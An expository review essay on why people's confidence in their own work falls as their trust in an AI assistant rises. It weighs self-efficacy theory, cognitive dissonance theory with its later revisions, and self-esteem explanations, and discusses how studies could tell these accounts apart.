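# Self-efficacy, cognitive dissonance and self-esteem as explanations for why people's confidence in their own work drops when they trust a machine

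## What trust, self-confidence, self-efficacy and self-esteem are, and what needs explaining

People who work with an AI system sometimes come to trust it more while growing less sure of their own ability. For example, a writer working on an essay might at first ask a chatbot only for synonyms and treat its suggestions warily. An hour later she is pasting in whole paragraphs for it to fix, and the results are good. She now trusts the chatbot with her argument as well as her wording, but she is less confident than when she started that she could finish the essay alone. Several psychological theories might explain her doubt, and they disagree about its cause. She may have become discouraged, reasoned away an uncomfortable thought, come to feel inferior to the chatbot, or formed a more accurate view of how well she writes.

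The pattern to explain is a trust-confidence divergence, in which a person's trust in a machine rises and their self-confidence falls over the same period of work. A writer who has always trusted the chatbot more than herself shows no divergence, because neither level has changed. Nor does a writer whose trust rose in March and whose confidence fell in June after a bad review, because the two changes happened in different periods. To detect a divergence, a researcher needs to measure both trust and self-confidence at the start and end of the period, using the same questions each time. If the researcher asks about AI in general beforehand and about one particular chatbot afterwards, the difference between the answers may not reflect any change in the person. Shajari, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself*, call the combination of rising trust and falling self-confidence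 a "cognitive asymmetry" in their experiment with a Pac-Man-playing agent.

### Trust and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone else because one expects them to do something that matters, even if one can't watch or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so a writer risks more by submitting a chatbot's summary of a court ruling she has not read than by letting it polish a birthday card. Trust is also more than predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees don't want to make themselves vulnerable to him by bringing it.

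Mayer and colleagues' definition assumes that the truster sees the other party as acting of its own will, which fits a chatbot awkwardly and an autopilot even less well. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* covers machines by defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. One tradition therefore treats trust as a willingness and the other as an attitude. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, by Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), traces this difference to the theories each field developed from. For the question here, we can combine the two and define trust in a machine as a person's expectation that it will help them reach their goal, along with a willingness to depend on it when they cannot fully check it.

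Reliance is what the person then does, such as following the advice, pasting in the paragraph or handing over the task. In Lee and See's model, beliefs about the machine shape the attitude of trust, trust shapes an intention to rely on the machine, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts an automated controller and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on. People can also rely on a machine without trusting it. A writer with ten minutes to her deadline may use a draft she thinks is probably full of errors.

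Distinguishing trust from reliance matters more for this question than for most. Researchers often measure trust through behaviour, such as how often people agree with the machine or how much they delegate to it, as Li and colleagues describe. But Lee and See list self-confidence as a separate influence on reliance. If the writer's opinion of the chatbot stays the same while her opinion of herself sinks, she will accept more of its edits. A researcher who counts accepted edits as trust will then record rising trust alongside falling self-confidence, even though the writer's trust hasn't changed.

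### Self-confidence, self-efficacy and self-esteem

Self-confidence is how sure a person is of their own work, whether a single answer or a whole task. For a single answer, it is in theory the probability that the choice was correct, according to *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*. For a whole task, it is a looser overall estimate, such as "I write decent essays". Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, call these local and global judgements, and describe how one can influence the other. For example, a student who struggles with one question in a physics exam might revise her view of her aptitude for physics and become less likely to take the subject again. The two judgements can also differ, as when a student is certain of one answer but still expects to fail the exam.

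Confidence can also be mistaken. Calibration is the match between how confident a person is and how often they are right. Someone who feels 90% sure of each of a hundred answers and gets seventy right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If working with a chatbot lowers her confidence to 70%, she judges her own accuracy better than she did before.

Self-efficacy, a term the psychologist Albert Bandura introduced in 1977, is a person's belief that they can carry out the actions a particular task requires. It concerns what a person can do, where self-confidence may concern something already done. A writer can be sure that the paragraph she has just finished is good, since there it is on the screen, and doubt that she could produce another. Self-efficacy is also distinct from skill. Maddux and Kleiman, in *Self-Efficacy*, imagine two students with the same mathematical ability, of whom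 only one believes she can use it in a test. They cite a 1984 study by Collins in which students of above-average ability but low self-efficacy solved about 65% of a set of difficult problems, against about 75% for equally able students with high self-efficacy. (Collins compared groups who already differed in their beliefs, so the ten points may not all be the work of belief. The able students with little faith in their ability were real enough, though.)

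Self-esteem is broader than self-efficacy. It is a person's overall evaluation of their own worth. *The Self-esteem Stability Scale (SESS) for Cross-Sectional Direct Assessment of Self-esteem Stability* quotes Morris Rosenberg's description of people with high self-esteem as respecting themselves while still recognising their faults. Such a person can admit without distress that she cannot write, while a surgeon may have no doubts about her surgical skill and still have a low opinion of herself. Whether a loss of self-efficacy affects self-esteem depends on how much the task matters to the person. In Maddux and Kleiman's example, doubts about athletic ability weigh heavily on someone who cares about athletics but hardly affect someone who doesn't.

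These distinctions also show up in data. In *Low self-esteem and the formation of global self-performance estimates in emerging adulthood*, participants with low self-esteem consistently underrated their performance, but showed no sign of trouble in building their ratings from the evidence of each task. *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* reports several of these measurements in the same people. Those who scored high on anxiety and depression gave lower estimates of their general perceptual and memory abilities, but the researchers found no significant difference in how they expected to do on the particular tests or in how they thought they had done. A fall on one of these measures is therefore weak evidence of a fall on another.

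### Alone, with the AI, and at using the AI

Even for a single task, self-efficacy is ambiguous when a person can use a machine. It can mean the belief that "I can do this alone", "I can do this with the AI" or "I am good at using AI", and studies often mix the three.

Suppose the writer rates all three out of seven. At nine in the morning she gives herself 6 for writing the essay alone, 5 for writing it with the chatbot and 3 for using chatbots well. By noon the ratings are 4, 7 and 5. Her success with the chatbot depends partly on what it contributes, so expecting more of it should raise the second rating. A morning's practice has raised the third. Only her confidence in writing alone has dropped. If a researcher asks her at both times, "How confident are you that you can write a good essay?", her answer could rise or fall depending on which belief she consults. *Authorship Drift* (Park,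 Arvi and colleagues, 2026), a study of 302 essay writers, avoided this ambiguity by including "on your own" in the question.

When people work with a machine, their confidence in the output can rise with their trust in the machine even if the output is no better. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people who were more comfortable delegating to AI before a work session tended to be more confident in the output afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Their output was not graded as more complete or valid than other people's.

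Questionnaires draw other distinctions. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, describe Wang and Chuang's "AI self-efficacy" scale, which measures people's belief in their ability to use and interact with AI. They also describe a survey in which Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked knowledge workers separately about their ability to do a task without AI, the AI's ability to do it, and their own ability to evaluate what the AI produced. Evaluating work is a different skill from producing it, since many people who could not write a sonnet can recognise a bad one. The writer at noon would score high on AI self-efficacy, so a high score is no evidence against a trust-confidence divergence.

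### Why the coincidence does not reveal the cause

Trust and self-confidence are separate things. A pilot can trust the autopilot and also be sure she could land the plane by hand. So when one goes up as the other goes down, the change needs an explanation, and there are at least four possible ones.

Trust may lower confidence. The writer trusts the chatbot and hands over the hard paragraphs, so she gets no evidence that she could have written them. Alternatively, low confidence may raise trust. She writes a poor opening, doubts herself, relies on the chatbot because she feels she must, and comes to think well of it. Repeated measurements help to separate these explanations because they show which change came first, though the earlier change did not necessarily cause the later one.

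A third factor may affect both the writer's trust in the chatbot and her confidence in her own work. Under time pressure, she writes clumsy sentences and thinks less of her work, and she also has no time to find the chatbot's mistakes. The quality of the chatbot's output could also affect both, because a fluent paragraph gives her a reason to trust it and a standard against which to judge her own prose. If a third factor explains the pattern, persuading her to trust the chatbot less would not raise her confidence, and "trusting machines undermines confidence" would be a misleading summary even where trust does rise as confidence falls.

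The last possibility is that the changes happen in different people. For example, a hundred writers might rate their trust in a machine and their confidence in themselves on seven-point scales. If trust rises by two points in twenty of them, self-confidence falls by two points in another twenty, and the other sixty don't change, average trust goes up by 0.4 and average self-confidence goes down by 0.4. No writer has both gained trust and lost self-confidence, so a theory of why the two changes occur together in one person would not explain these averages.

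Surveys taken only once are even weaker evidence. Akgun and Toker, who surveyed 891 students once, describe such data as a snapshot that supports no inference about cause or order. Such surveys also compare people with each other, whereas the divergence is a change within a person. Even if everyone's self-confidence falls during a study, the people who trust AI more could well be the more self-confident ones throughout.

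### The competing explanations, and how to tell them apart

According to self-efficacy theory, people build belief in their abilities from evidence such as their own successes and the performances of others. A machine that does the work leaves them with fewer successes and a daunting performance to compare themselves with. According to cognitive dissonance theory, a writer who thinks she is capable but notices how much she relies on a chatbot feels discomfort because the two thoughts conflict, and she may lower her opinion of her ability to relieve it. The self-standards model, which Jeff Stone and Joel Cooper published in 2001, adds that whether her self-esteem affects this process depends on the standard she has in mind. According to the self-esteem explanation, a machine's superiority at something she prides herself on hurts her sense of worth and, with it, her confidence at the task.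 The rival to all three is ordinary learning, in which she has seen better evidence of how good she is and corrected her estimate.

All four explanations predict that self-confidence will fall, so observing the fall does not favour any of them. Researchers who want to choose between them have to measure other things.

To measure a drop in self-confidence, researchers also need to ask people the same questions about the same machine and task before the work begins. Without this baseline, they may mistake people who always rate themselves low for people who lost confidence because of the machine.

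It also needs a control group that does the same task without the machine, with people assigned to the groups at random, because writing a timed essay is discouraging in itself. If self-confidence falls by 0.8 points among people with a chatbot and by 0.6 among people without one, the chatbot accounts for about 0.2 points of the drop and the essay for about 0.6.

To tell whether ordinary learning explains a drop in confidence, the researcher has to test people's skill without the machine, before and after, and compare the results with what they believe about themselves. If they began overconfident and their confidence moved towards their real performance, learning is a sufficient explanation. If they began well calibrated and their confidence fell while their skill held steady, learning in this sense does not explain the drop. In a third case, their skill has declined and the new doubt is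 correct. Katyal and Fleming point out that comparing one self-rating with one test score cannot distinguish poor insight from a habit of choosing high numbers. Researchers can make that distinction by collecting confidence ratings on many separate answers.

In dissonance theory, discomfort drives the change of belief, so a test of this explanation has to measure discomfort. The timing matters because lowering one's opinion of oneself is supposed to relieve the discomfort, which may be gone by the time people fill in a questionnaire at the end of the session. Testing the self-esteem explanation requires measuring self-worth as well as task confidence. It also requires recording how much the task matters to each person, since someone who has never cared about writing shouldn't mind much if a chatbot does it better.

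## Self-efficacy theory and what a machine partner changes

Albert Bandura developed self-efficacy theory to explain why some treatments for phobias work better than others. In participant modelling, one of the most successful, the therapist does the feared thing first, then does it together with the client, using whatever protective aids the client needs and withdrawing them as the client improves. But a client who touches a spider with a therapist beside her may credit only the therapist for the success. Bandura therefore had to explain how people who succeed with a lot of help come to believe they can succeed without it. The same question applies to a writer who has just finished a good essay with a chatbot.

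### Efficacy expectations and outcome expectations

Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy: Toward a Unifying Theory of Behavioral Change*, distinguishes outcome expectations from efficacy expectations. An outcome expectation is a person's estimate that a behaviour will lead to a particular result. An efficacy expectation, or self-efficacy, is the person's belief that they can carry out the behaviour. A smoker may be certain that quitting would improve her health and equally certain that she can't quit, so giving her more information about lung disease won't help her.

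Trust in a machine is mostly an outcome expectation. A writer who trusts one expects to get a better paragraph back if she pastes in a weak one, and she doesn't doubt that she can do the pasting. Her belief that she could write the better paragraph herself is an efficacy expectation about a different behaviour, and the definitions don't connect the two expectations. If rising trust lowers her self-efficacy, it must do so by changing the evidence she uses to judge her own ability.

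Efficacy expectations also vary in what Bandura calls magnitude, generality and strength, which a single seven-point rating combines. Magnitude is how difficult a task the writer thinks she can manage, and it has dropped if she still feels sure of emails but no longer of essays. Generality is how widely her expectations apply, so her doubt may be limited to essays or extend to everything she writes. Strength is how firmly she believes she can do the task, and if that belief is weak enough, one bad paragraph can end it.

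Self-efficacy beliefs influence what people attempt, how hard they try and how long they keep going. Someone who gives up early misses the experience that would have corrected her doubt, so low self-efficacy can last a long time even when it is inaccurate.

### The four sources, with a machine at hand

In Bandura's theory, people judge their efficacy from their own successes and failures, from watching others, from what others tell them, and from their bodily and emotional state.

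Self-efficacy depends most on a person's own successes. Repeated failures lower it, particularly when they come early, but an occasional failure has little effect on someone with a long record of success. Bandura expected successes to raise self-efficacy more when people attribute them to skill than to "fortuitous or special external aids", and the more extensive the aids, the more likely people are to credit them for the success. A chatbot that can write a whole essay is about as extensive an aid as a writer could have.

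However, this argument predicts only that self-efficacy won't rise. If the writer gives the chatbot all the credit for a good essay, she learns nothing about her own ability, and her self-efficacy should stay the same. It might fall if she tries to write a paragraph alone, fails, and blames her ability, or if she notices that she has stopped improving. According to Bandura, people who have setbacks but see themselves making progress gain more self-efficacy than people who succeed but see their performance levelling off. Someone who uses a chatbot from the start may produce good essays immediately and then see no progress.

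The machine can also strengthen this source. Bandura explicitly rejected the idea that people must work unaided to become convinced of their competence. He thought the best results came from using powerful aids to develop the ability, then removing them, then letting people succeed by themselves in varied circumstances. A chatbot could serve well in the first stage, but the later stages are a problem because a writer with a deadline has little reason to close it once it has become useful. Bandura also held that success with little effort suggests high ability, so a writer who overlooks the chatbot's contribution may credit an easy success to her own talent.

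Watching others succeed is a weaker source of self-efficacy because it depends on comparison. Seeing other people manage a task suggests that one could manage it too, or at least improve. Bandura cites studies in which people with phobias benefited more from watching someone struggle and succeed than from watching an expert succeed with ease. They also benefited more when the person they watched resembled them. A chatbot that produces a polished paragraph in three seconds does not visibly struggle or resemble the writer using it, so by this reasoning its performance should give her little encouragement.

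Whether it should discourage her is less clear. People don't usually doubt their arithmetic because a calculator is faster. In *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency*, Bandura (1982) describes people as at risk of self-disparagement when they feel ineffectual while *similar* others succeed. But he also reports that the mere sight of a formidable-looking opponent lowered people's belief in their physical abilities. So the prediction depends on whether she regards the chatbot as a tool or as another writer, which experiments on being outdone by a machine address more directly. A chatbot might even help if it showed her a clumsy first draft and how to repair it, because she could copy the method.

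Persuasion is weaker still, because telling people that they can cope creates expectations that no experience supports and the next failure easily destroys. If a chatbot calls the writer's draft excellent and her editor then rejects it, she has reason to distrust both the chatbot's praise and her own ability. Encouragement works better alongside practical help, such as an outline to start from. People who are told they are capable and also get temporary aids tend to try harder than people who get only the aids.

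Bodily and emotional state affects self-efficacy because people take tension as a sign that they are about to do badly. A chatbot that removes the dread of a blank page should make the writer feel more capable, at least while the chatbot is open. Bandura observed, however, that people may act boldly where they have safeguards and keep all their doubts about situations without them. The writer's calm may likewise depend on the chatbot. But people can benefit from a safeguard they never use. Bandura describes research in which people who could control an unpleasant event, but didn't, were less anxious simply because they knew they could. A writer who has the chatbot available but finishes the essay without it gets both the calm and a success of her own.

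### Proxy agency and its price

The most direct link between trust and lower self-efficacy comes from Bandura's later work. People often get what they want by influencing someone who has the knowledge or power to get it for them. Bandura called this proxy control in 1982, and in *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency* he lists proxy agency alongside individual agency, where people act for themselves, and collective agency, where they act together.

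Bandura points out that people acquire skills through long hours of arduous work, have to keep working to maintain them, and bear the responsibility when things go wrong. Proxy control is attractive because it avoids much of this. In his view, it also brings "restriction of one's own efficacy" and a security that depends on the competence and favour of others. People who doubt themselves are more inclined to depend on a proxy, which gives them fewer chances to build the skills they lack, so self-doubt and dependence can reinforce each other.

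As the writer trusts the chatbot more, she writes fewer paragraphs herself and has fewer successes of her own. Her belief in her writing ability weakens, so she gives the next difficult paragraph to the chatbot too. Her skill may also weaken from disuse, which is a poor explanation for a change within an hour but a more reasonable one to look for in studies that last a whole course.

The evidence is stronger for one half of this loop than for the other. Bandura cites experiments by Miller and her associates, who led some people to believe they were better at coping with a threat and others to believe they were less skilled. The first group dealt with the threat themselves, while the second readily let someone else do it. This is good evidence that self-doubt leads people to hand over control, but not that handing over control leads to self-doubt, which is the half needed to explain a divergence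 between trust and confidence.

Such decisions probably depend on how people compare themselves with the proxy. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* proposes that people must see an authority as more capable than themselves before they are motivated to give up decisions to it. Its participants rated their own efficacy at 7.64 on average for an easy task and 4.73 for a hard one, on a scale where 6 was neutral. Someone might therefore start delegating because the task became harder, even if her opinion of the proxy stayed the same.

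*Give a Man a Fish or Teach a Man to Fish*, a paper on help within work teams, reviews research finding that help can make people feel inferior if it keeps them dependent. But they may not feel this way when the helper is an expert or a leader instead of a peer. A writer who regards the chatbot as an expert could therefore accept its paragraphs without embarrassment, though on Bandura's account she would still miss out on the practice of writing them.

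### Doing worse after a subordinate role

People can also fail to use skills they have already shown they have. In 1978 Ellen Langer and Ann Benevento published experiments on what they called self-induced dependence. People who had done a task well were put in a subordinate role, and when they returned to the task they did it worse. Bandura, reviewing Langer's wider research on illusory incompetence, adds that the mere presence of a highly confident person can also undermine people's use of routine skills. This is slightly worrying for people who work with chatbots that always sound confident.

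The result is suggestive, but a drop in performance doesn't establish a drop in self-efficacy, and Bandura wrote that the mechanism remained to be clarified. He thought lowered self-efficacy was the likely one, because other experimenters had changed people's beliefs about their physical strength and found that those with lower beliefs showed less endurance. In one of these experiments, raising women's beliefs and lowering men's eliminated a large existing difference in strength. These experiments show that belief can affect performance, but not that a subordinate role lowers performance by changing belief. No replication of the 1978 experiments is easy to find.

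They are also difficult to apply to AI because the writer isn't the chatbot's subordinate. If either is called the assistant, it is the chatbot. The comparison is closer when the machine sets the direction and the person tidies up, as when an editor spends her day correcting commas in machine-written articles. If the effect depends on the role, a person who directs the machine should be less vulnerable than one who cleans up after it, even if both rely on it for the same number of words.

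### General beliefs and single cases

Much of the argument so far assumes that what happens on particular tasks changes a person's general belief about their ability. In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) measured people's beliefs about their own ability and the AI's, both in general and on particular tasks. They asked 240 US residents to judge whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, given each person's age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. The AI, a simple decision tree, was right 77% of the time.

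Spitzer and Holstein randomly assigned 60 participants to each of four groups. One group saw charts of how income varied with the four facts, another saw charts of how the AI's accuracy varied with them, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then rated how capable they and the AI were at the task in general. Then, for each of twelve cases, they rated from 0 to 100% how well suited they and the AI each were to judge it, and chose whether to delegate it. Finally, they judged all twelve cases themselves.

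In every group, participants' average ratings of themselves on single cases were within three percentage points of their general self-ratings, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. But they rated the AI higher on single cases than in general. The gap was 9.8 points for people who saw no charts, 6.5 for those who saw charts of the income data, 3.0 for those who saw charts of the AI's accuracy, and 8.5 for those who saw both. Only the 3.0-point gap was not significant.

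People who thought well of the AI in general also rated it higher on single cases, but this link was much weaker among those who had seen both kinds of chart, where the regression coefficient dropped from 0.47 to about 0.10. People who thought well of themselves in general likewise rated themselves higher on single cases, and the charts had no detectable effect on that link.

Spitzer and Holstein call the higher case ratings "AI optimism". The name slightly overstates the finding, because the gap is between two ratings rather than between a rating and the AI's real accuracy. Participants also gave their general ratings on a seven-point agreement scale and their case ratings on a slider, so the change of scale may explain some of the 9.8-point gap.

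Spitzer and Holstein suggest that participants' beliefs about themselves stayed steady because people protect their identity and self-esteem by resisting unwelcome information, though the study measured neither. Bandura's theory offers another explanation. Participants never saw the AI's answers or learned whether their own were right. With only charts to go on, they had no successes or failures to learn from and no AI performance to compare with their own. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether working with an AI lowers self-efficacy over time.

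It does show how doubt about a single case leads to delegation. Participants' self-ratings varied more from case to case than their ratings of the AI did (a typical spread of 11.6 points, compared with 8.4). They were more likely to delegate a case when they rated themselves lower than usual on it. In the group without charts, a lower-than-usual self-rating had nearly three times the statistical weight of a higher-than-usual rating of the AI. Some of that doubt was useful. People who rated themselves above their usual level on a case tended to get worse results with the AI, apparently because they kept cases they should have delegated.

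### What the theory predicts

If self-efficacy theory explains the divergence, people should lose the most confidence where the machine replaces their own successes and the least where they keep doing the work. If two writers trust a chatbot equally, but one has it write her paragraphs and the other has it criticise paragraphs she has written, the first should lose more confidence. Writing experiments that compare kinds of help can test this. Self-efficacy should even rise when the machine hands work to the person. Spitzer and Holstein describe an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI delegated some of the work to people, whose self-efficacy, performance and satisfaction all improved.

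Trust should affect self-efficacy only through what it leads people to do. Someone whose employer makes her use a machine she distrusts should lose self-efficacy much as a willing user does, provided the machine takes over the same work and she credits it with the result. Someone who trusts the machine completely but rarely uses it should lose little. A study could separate these cases by measuring trust and recording which parts the person and the machine each wrote.

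The loss of confidence should also be larger in beginners than in people with a long record of success, and it should be reversible. After writing a few demanding paragraphs well on her own, a writer should regain her confidence, unless she has lost the skill in the meantime.

In self-efficacy theory, confidence can fall without any discomfort. Anxiety can lower self-efficacy, since it is one of the four sources, but a contented writer who has let a chatbot write everything for a month should still come to doubt that she could do it alone. If researchers found that self-confidence fell only in people who felt uneasy about their reliance, the theory would have trouble explaining it.

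Self-efficacy theory is harder to separate from ordinary learning, because Bandura's four sources of self-efficacy are themselves kinds of evidence about ability. But the theory expects people to make mistakes with this evidence that a purely accurate learner would not. For example, a writer who composed most of a good essay might underrate herself by crediting the chatbot with all of it. The theory is also better at predicting that self-efficacy will fail to rise than that it will fall. In a short experiment, people using a chatbot might stay as confident as they were at the start, while people writing alone grow more confident. A researcher who studied only the chatbot group would report no effect.

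## Cognitive dissonance theory and the self-standards model

In cognitive dissonance theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957, a writer loses confidence only after she feels uncomfortable because relying on a chatbot conflicts with her belief that she is a capable writer. According to self-efficacy theory, she can lose confidence without this discomfort.

### Inconsistency, discomfort and relief

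Festinger used the word "cognition" for anything people know or believe about the world, themselves or their own behaviour. Two cognitions are consonant if one follows from the other, and dissonant if the opposite of one follows from the other. A man who stands in the rain and sees that he is dry holds two dissonant cognitions, because people who stand in the rain get wet. Many pairs are neither, such as a writer's opinion of her chatbot and her opinion of her dentist, because they have no bearing on each other.

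A person may expect one belief to follow from another because of experience or custom as well as logic, so what is dissonant for one person may not be for someone else. Festinger (1962), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, explains dissonance most simply as a broken expectation. He observes that a very self-confident person might expect to succeed at everything, while someone with a low opinion of himself expects to fail. Failure would be dissonant for the confident person but consonant for the other.

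Dissonance is unpleasant, and in the theory it motivates people much as hunger does. But hungry people can nearly always find something to eat, as Festinger points out, whereas people who can change neither their behaviour nor their opinions may have to live with dissonance for a long time.

People can reduce dissonance in three ways. A smoker who knows that smoking is dangerous can change one of the two cognitions, by quitting or by deciding that the research is wrong. She can add cognitions that support smoking, such as the thought that it keeps her thin. Or she can make the conflict less important by telling herself that nobody lives for ever.

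The cognition that changes is usually the one least resistant to change. Beliefs about plain facts are very resistant, so a writer who watched herself paste in a paragraph can't easily come to believe that she wrote it. A belief is also resistant if it fits with many others, because giving it up would create dissonance with all of them.

Discomfort can have causes other than dissonance. Festinger's example was a driver on a lonely road at night who has a flat tyre and no jack. He is frustrated, but nothing he knows contradicts anything else he knows. A writer who envies a chatbot's speed may be just as unhappy as one who feels dissonance, and a questionnaire that measures only how bad people feel won't distinguish the two.

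### The one-dollar and twenty-dollar experiment

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested the theory on 71 male students at Stanford University. Each student spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools and another half hour giving 48 pegs quarter turns. The experimenter then told him that the study was about expectations, and that an assistant normally told the next participant how enjoyable the tasks were. Because the assistant couldn't come that day, the experimenter asked the student to fill in and to be on call in future. He offered some students one dollar and others twenty, a large sum for the work. A control group did the same dull tasks but didn't describe them to another participant.

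The "next participant" was a young woman who worked for the experimenters. When she said that a friend had found the experiment boring, most students assured her that it was very interesting. Then an interviewer, supposedly evaluating experiments for the psychology department, asked each student to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 among students who got twenty dollars, and +1.35 among those who got only one dollar and so had less reason to lie.

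This is the classic induced-compliance experiment, in which people argue for a view they don't hold and a researcher then measures their attitude. Festinger and Carlsmith predicted the result from a ratio. If D is the sum of the cognitions that are dissonant with the lie and C is the sum of those that are consonant with it, the amount of dissonance depends on:

D / (D + C)

The ratio also weights each cognition by its importance. Suppose a student's belief that the tasks were dull has a weight of 4, and his belief that the lie helps science has a weight of 3. If a dollar adds 1 to C, the ratio is 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5. If twenty dollars adds 9, the ratio is 4 / (4 + 12), or 0.25. These weights are only illustrative, but the ratio is always lower for twenty dollars as long as twenty dollars has a larger weight than one dollar. A better reason for lying means less dissonance, so the student has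 less need to change his mind about the pegs.

The three groups barely differed when they rated something unrelated to the lie, how much they had learned about their own ability at the tasks. Raters who studied recordings of the conversations scored the twenty-dollar students slightly higher on every measure, including persuasiveness, so the one-dollar students had not convinced themselves by arguing harder. Festinger also describes an experiment by Arthur Cohen, who paid people 50 cents, $1, $5 or $10 to write essays against their own opinions. The less Cohen paid them, the more their opinions moved towards what they had written.

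The 1959 experiment has weaknesses. Each average comes from only 20 students. Festinger and Carlsmith excluded 11 others, seven from the one-dollar group and four from the twenty-dollar group, for reasons such as suspecting the trick, refusing the job or telling the woman the truth. Some of them may have been the students least likely to come to believe the lie, and most came from the one-dollar group, which was predicted to believe it. The experimenters also didn't measure discomfort, but inferred it from the change of opinion it was supposed to explain.

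### Three revisions and what they say about the self

Later experiments suggested that inconsistency alone often wasn't enough to change people's attitudes. Attitudes changed more reliably when people had chosen to act against their views, couldn't undo it, and could have foreseen an unwanted result. Researchers proposed three revisions of the theory to explain this, with different roles for self-esteem.

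Elliot Aronson, who had studied under Festinger, proposed in 1968 that dissonance requires a clash with a person's view of themselves. In his self-consistency model, the student is bothered because he misled a stranger for a dollar and thinks of himself as a good person, not because "the tasks were dull" contradicts "I said they were fun". *Cognitive Dissonance*, a later overview with the same title as Festinger's article, describes the self-view in Aronson's model as that of a "decent and sensible person". People with high self-esteem expect to behave well, so bad behaviour causes them more dissonance. Misleading the stranger would bother the student less if he already considered himself a liar.

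Claude Steele's self-affirmation theory, published in 1988, makes the opposite prediction about self-esteem. It holds that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, and that dissonance threatens this self-image. They can leave the inconsistency unresolved if they restore their self-image some other way. The student can remind himself that he is a loyal friend and go on thinking that the pegs were dull. Self-esteem is therefore a resource, because people with high self-esteem have more good qualities to recall and so should change their attitudes less.

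In the New Look model, which Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio published in 1984, self-esteem plays no part in dissonance. People feel dissonance when they see themselves as responsible for an unwanted result, because they chose freely and could have foreseen it. They then try to see the result as less bad. For example, they can tell themselves that misleading the young woman did her no harm because the tasks really were enjoyable. In this model, inconsistency often leads to unwanted results but doesn't itself cause the discomfort.

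People also avoid responsibility when they can. Gosling, Denizeau and Oberlé had students at the University of Paris write essays against their own views of the university's admissions policy. Some students then rated how responsible they were for the essay. They used the rating to deny responsibility, and their attitudes to the policy didn't change. Students who weren't given the rating scale changed their attitudes.

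### The objection that the theory is now about self-esteem

Greenwald and Ronis objected in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance* (1978) that the revised theory had become a different theory under the same name. They wrote before Steele's theory and the New Look appeared, but Aronson had already made the self-concept central, and Robert Wicklund and Jack Brehm had argued in 1976 that dissonance reduction requires personal responsibility.

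Under the revised theory, some of Festinger's examples no longer counted as dissonance. One was a person standing in the rain without getting wet, which nobody is responsible for. Some of his evidence no longer counted either. He had cited rumours of coming disasters that spread in India after an earthquake in 1934, among people who had felt the shock but suffered no damage. He thought they were frightened with nothing to fear, and that the rumours made sense of their fear. But they had not caused the earthquake, so they had no dissonance to reduce.

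The objection is mainly about what motivates people to change. Festinger's explanation of the 1959 experiment depends on the conflict between "I believe X" and "I agreed to argue for not-X". Greenwald and Ronis argue that in the revised theory, the important conflict could just as well be between "I caused something bad" and "I am a good person who doesn't do such things". Someone who changes an attitude to resolve that conflict is protecting their self-esteem, and psychologists had described this well before 1957.

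They suspected that experimenters had mostly tested situations in which inconsistency and threats to the self occur together, and had noticed the self-protection because its effects were easier to see. They didn't conclude that Festinger was wrong. Gawronski and Strack (2012), in *Cognitive Consistency as a Basic Principle of Social Information Processing*, take a similar view. They point out that Festinger's examples of the man in the rain and someone with contradictory beliefs about travel to the moon can be explained without referring to the self, and they argue that consistency matters in thinking far beyond attitude change.

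The objection matters because dissonance and threatened self-esteem are supposed to be separate explanations of why people lose confidence in their own work when they trust a machine. If researchers adopt a version of dissonance theory that is really about self-esteem, a drop in confidence that fits one explanation will also fit the other. The explanations remain distinct only if inconsistency can cause dissonance in people whose general sense of worth is not under threat.

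### The self-standards model

In *A Self-Standards Model of Cognitive Dissonance* (2001), Jeff Stone and Joel Cooper try to settle when each of the three revisions is right. They start by noting that in all three, a person does something and then judges it against a standard. The revisions differ over which standard people use, and Stone and Cooper propose that this depends on what comes to mind in the situation.

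Suppose the writer submits an essay whose conclusion the chatbot wrote. She may judge this by a normative standard, meaning what most people would expect of anyone, as in the situation the New Look describes. If most people think an author should write her own conclusions, she has fallen short whatever she thinks of herself, so her self-esteem doesn't affect how much dissonance she feels.

She may instead judge it by a personal standard, meaning what she expects of herself. She has then let herself down if she prides herself on her endings, but has done nothing surprising if she never expected to write a good one. People with high self-esteem should therefore feel more dissonance when they use a personal standard, as Aronson predicted.

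Once she feels the discomfort, its effect depends on which of her good qualities she thinks of, if any. Remembering that she is a generous friend may comfort her without changing her view of the essay. People with high self-esteem have more such qualities to remember, so they should have less need to change an attitude, as Steele predicted. But remembering that she is an original writer should increase her discomfort, because it reminds her of the standard she failed to meet.

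| What comes to mind | Role of self-esteem | Who should change their attitude most |
|---|---|---|
| What most people would expect | None | No difference by self-esteem |
| What she expects of herself | Expectation | People with high self-esteem |
| Good qualities unrelated to what she did | Resource | People with low self-esteem |
| Good qualities that bear on what she did | Expectation | People with high self-esteem |

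The model allows self-esteem to raise, lower or not affect attitude change, so it can explain almost any result after the fact. To test it, researchers have to control what participants are thinking about. Stone did this in *Self-consistency for low self-esteem in dissonance processes* by reminding some people of personal standards and others of normative ones. In *The effect of self-attribute relevance on how self-esteem moderates attitude change*, Stone and Cooper varied which good qualities people had in mind. A study of AI users that records their self-esteem but not the standard they are applying is not evidence for or against the model.

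### What conflicts when the partner is a machine

A person can believe that a chatbot writes well and that she writes less well without feeling dissonance, just as she can believe that a crane is stronger than she is. If dissonance explains the divergence, as Shajari and colleagues suggest, she must hold a third belief, such as "I am competent and needed here", that conflicts with something she has seen or done.

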